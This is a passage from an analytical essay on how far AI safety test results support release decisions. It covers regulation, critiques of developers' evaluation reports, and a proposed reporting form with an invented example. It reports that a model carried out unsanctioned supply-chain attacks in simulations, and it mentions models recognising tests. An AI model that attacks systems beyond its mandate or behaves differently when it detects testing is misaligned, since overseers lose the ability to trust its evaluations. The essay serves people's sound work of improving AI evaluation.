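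This accurately describes what the institute's tests can establish. The institute doesn't approve systems, so a company can't honestly cite the tests as a certificate, but the institute also has no power to stop a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written shortly before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, argued that this approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance. It called for legal powers to replace the voluntary arrangement, and for tests of AI systems in the settings where people use them.

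In the AI Safety Institute's pilot approach, a clean result also affects how much testing follows. Automated tests take a few days. The institute moves on to one or two weeks of manual work, and then to several weeks of expert red teaming, only if the earlier results are concerning or surprising. If the automated tests catch 60% of dangerous models, the whole sequence can't catch more than 60%, however good the experts are. The institute called it an open question whether the quick tests would miss problems that the longer ones would find.

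In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such a comparison can show that a new model needs more caution than the last one, but a favourable result wouldn't show that the new model was safe, because the last one might have been unsafe.

OpenAI took a more precautionary approach to Astra's hacking abilities. In August 2026, weeks before it designated Astra as Critical, it said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level. This meant that the tests had not provided enough reassurance, not that the model had the ability. OpenAI treated this as a reason to tighten security instead of waiting for proof of danger.

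The decision rule shows why this can be sensible. Suppose needless safeguards are a twentieth as bad as a needless delay. If L is 100 for a delay, it is 2,000 for safeguards. A developer should then add safeguards once the odds of danger exceed 1 in 2,000, but delay only if they exceed 1 in 100. Between those levels, it should release the model with safeguards, assuming they work well.

Anthropic made a precautionary decision of this kind about biological weapons in 2025, when it applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. But the tests did make the risk plausible, and Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in taking the precautions. The evidence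 was enough to justify safeguards, though it would not have supported a public claim that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic later found that Opus 5.5 had reached one weapons threshold but not the next. These two claims need different evidence. Tests can show directly that a model has reached a threshold, but the claim that it remains below the next one is an inability argument, which requires the model to fall short of that threshold by a wide enough margin.

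### What the law asks developers to show

An early version of a 2024 California bill would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues called such requirements nebulous because they did not specify what evidence a developer would need or how to combine different kinds of evidence. The governor later vetoed the bill.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues note that this category covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with those duties. A developer that signs it agrees to proceed only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must define risk levels in advance and leave a safety margin for errors,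 including the possibility that its tests missed some of the model's capabilities. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

This is much closer to the precautionary default than to the permissive one. A clean result isn't enough unless the developer explains why it makes the risk acceptable. However, the developer largely chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both comply while accepting quite different risks. The requirement to say when the justification would fail may be the most useful part. For example, a company that argues its model is safe because it can't plan a long cyberattack would have to reconsider if a new tool let the model plan one.

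When a law requires an audit, as in Illinois, the auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. But a company could pass an audit limited to these checks even if its tests were insensitive. To judge whether the results support a release, the auditor also has to assess the sensitivity of the tests, the assumptions behind the conclusion and the pass mark.

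Other proposals would put more of the burden on the government. The blogger thezvi reports that Calvin also criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. To Calvin, the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model, and its wording appeared intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous ones. A clean result would be very valuable to a developer under such a law, because officials would need strong evidence of danger to overcome it, and they could rarely get that evidence without access to the model. Thezvi considered the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

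Companies' own rules can be even looser. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the company's 2026 policy as built on flexibility and a "strong argument" for safety, and points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The policy calls for a report on overall risk every three to six months. Outsiders can criticise the arguments in those reports, but they have to trust Anthropic to decide whether an argument is strong enough.

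### Conclusions that outrun the results

Companies don't always explain how they got from their results to their conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports on dangerous capabilities from several leading developers. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully, but did not explain why such high scores still fell short of its threshold or what scores would have crossed it.

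Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, but it shared only the results of six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is little evidence of safety if Opus 4 is well above the dangerous level.

How companies ran and scored their tests could also change the results greatly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

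None of this shows that the companies' conclusions were wrong. The laboratory trial with beginners suggests that a model can beat experts on written tests and still help much less in practice, so OpenAI may have had good reason to think o3 fell short. But if no score on the written tests could have convinced OpenAI that the model was dangerous, those tests were not severe tests of its conclusion. OpenAI should have said what other evidence it relied on.

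Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which should take very little effort. He also doubted that good evaluations would have much effect on companies' decisions. If he is right, better reports would be more useful to regulators and the public than to the companies that write them.

### Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations

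In November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for better safety evaluations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic explained that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the developer means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

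Anthropic gave three priorities: define what a test should measure before running it, check AI graders against human judgement, and report the uncertainty in the results. It also recommended documenting the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. Business Standard adds that the company wants developers to distinguish between tests that observe how a model behaves and tests of whether a change caused that behaviour. For instance, a developer that sees fewer harmful answers after retraining a model needs to compare it with a version that was not retrained before crediting the retraining.

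Anthropic wants tests to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test of refusals but fail people who need support. It also tests whole conversations, with another AI model playing the user, and fails the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. In one example, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions may look harmless, but together they reveal the plan.

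A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, just as more tries give an attack more chances to succeed. Readers therefore need to know whether a failure rate is measured per answer or per conversation.

These recommendations would improve measurements, but following them wouldn't by itself show how much a clean result should lower anyone's estimate of the risk. None of the three priorities requires a developer to measure how often its test would catch a flawed model, or to announce beforehand which result would stop a release.

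### What a report of a clean result should state

Kaur reviewed nine published documents from leading developers and found only one rate of harmful answers reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of related prompts were correlated. Kaur calls this review preliminary, but a developer already has most of the missing facts when it runs the test.

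Kaur proposes that developers complete a form for each kind of harm and each model, giving the counts, the uncertainty, the evidence that the test can detect the harm, and the strongest claim the result supports. If the failure may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur also wants developers to register their criteria before testing. Under the proposal, independent bodies would hold test prompts that developers haven't seen and check whether a test's design suits the claim.

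The table combines the main parts of this form with the conditions others would need to interpret or repeat the test. The example is invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The public version complies with fewer than 1 in 500 requests for working malware |
| System tested | A dated version of the model, with its public system prompt and filters |
| Choice of requests | 300 families of ten related requests, drawn at random from 2,000 families |
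| Pass mark | No failures, registered before the test |
| Result | No failures in 3,000 requests, with one answer to each |
| Correlation within families | At most 0.1 |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 0.10% from the raw count, or about 0.19% after allowing for the families |
| Sensitivity | The test flagged 18 of 20 models trained to comply with about 1 in 500 such requests |
| False alarms | The test flagged 1 of 20 sound models |
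| Likelihood ratio | About 0.11 |
| Recognition of the test | The model mentioned testing in 4% of answers, and the true rate is unknown |
| Not covered | Languages other than English, long conversations, and attackers who adapt |
| Basis for the decision | L, the prior odds, and any other evidence |

If L is 100, the release should go ahead only if the remaining risk is below about 1%. A reader who began with even odds that the model was unsafe would still put the chance at 9.5% after a clean result, and should want more evidence before a release. A reader who began at 5% would now be at about 0.6% and could accept a release. But with only 20 planted flaws, the test's sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 68%. That would leave the second reader at 1.7%, so that reader should probably ask for a test with more planted flaws before agreeing.
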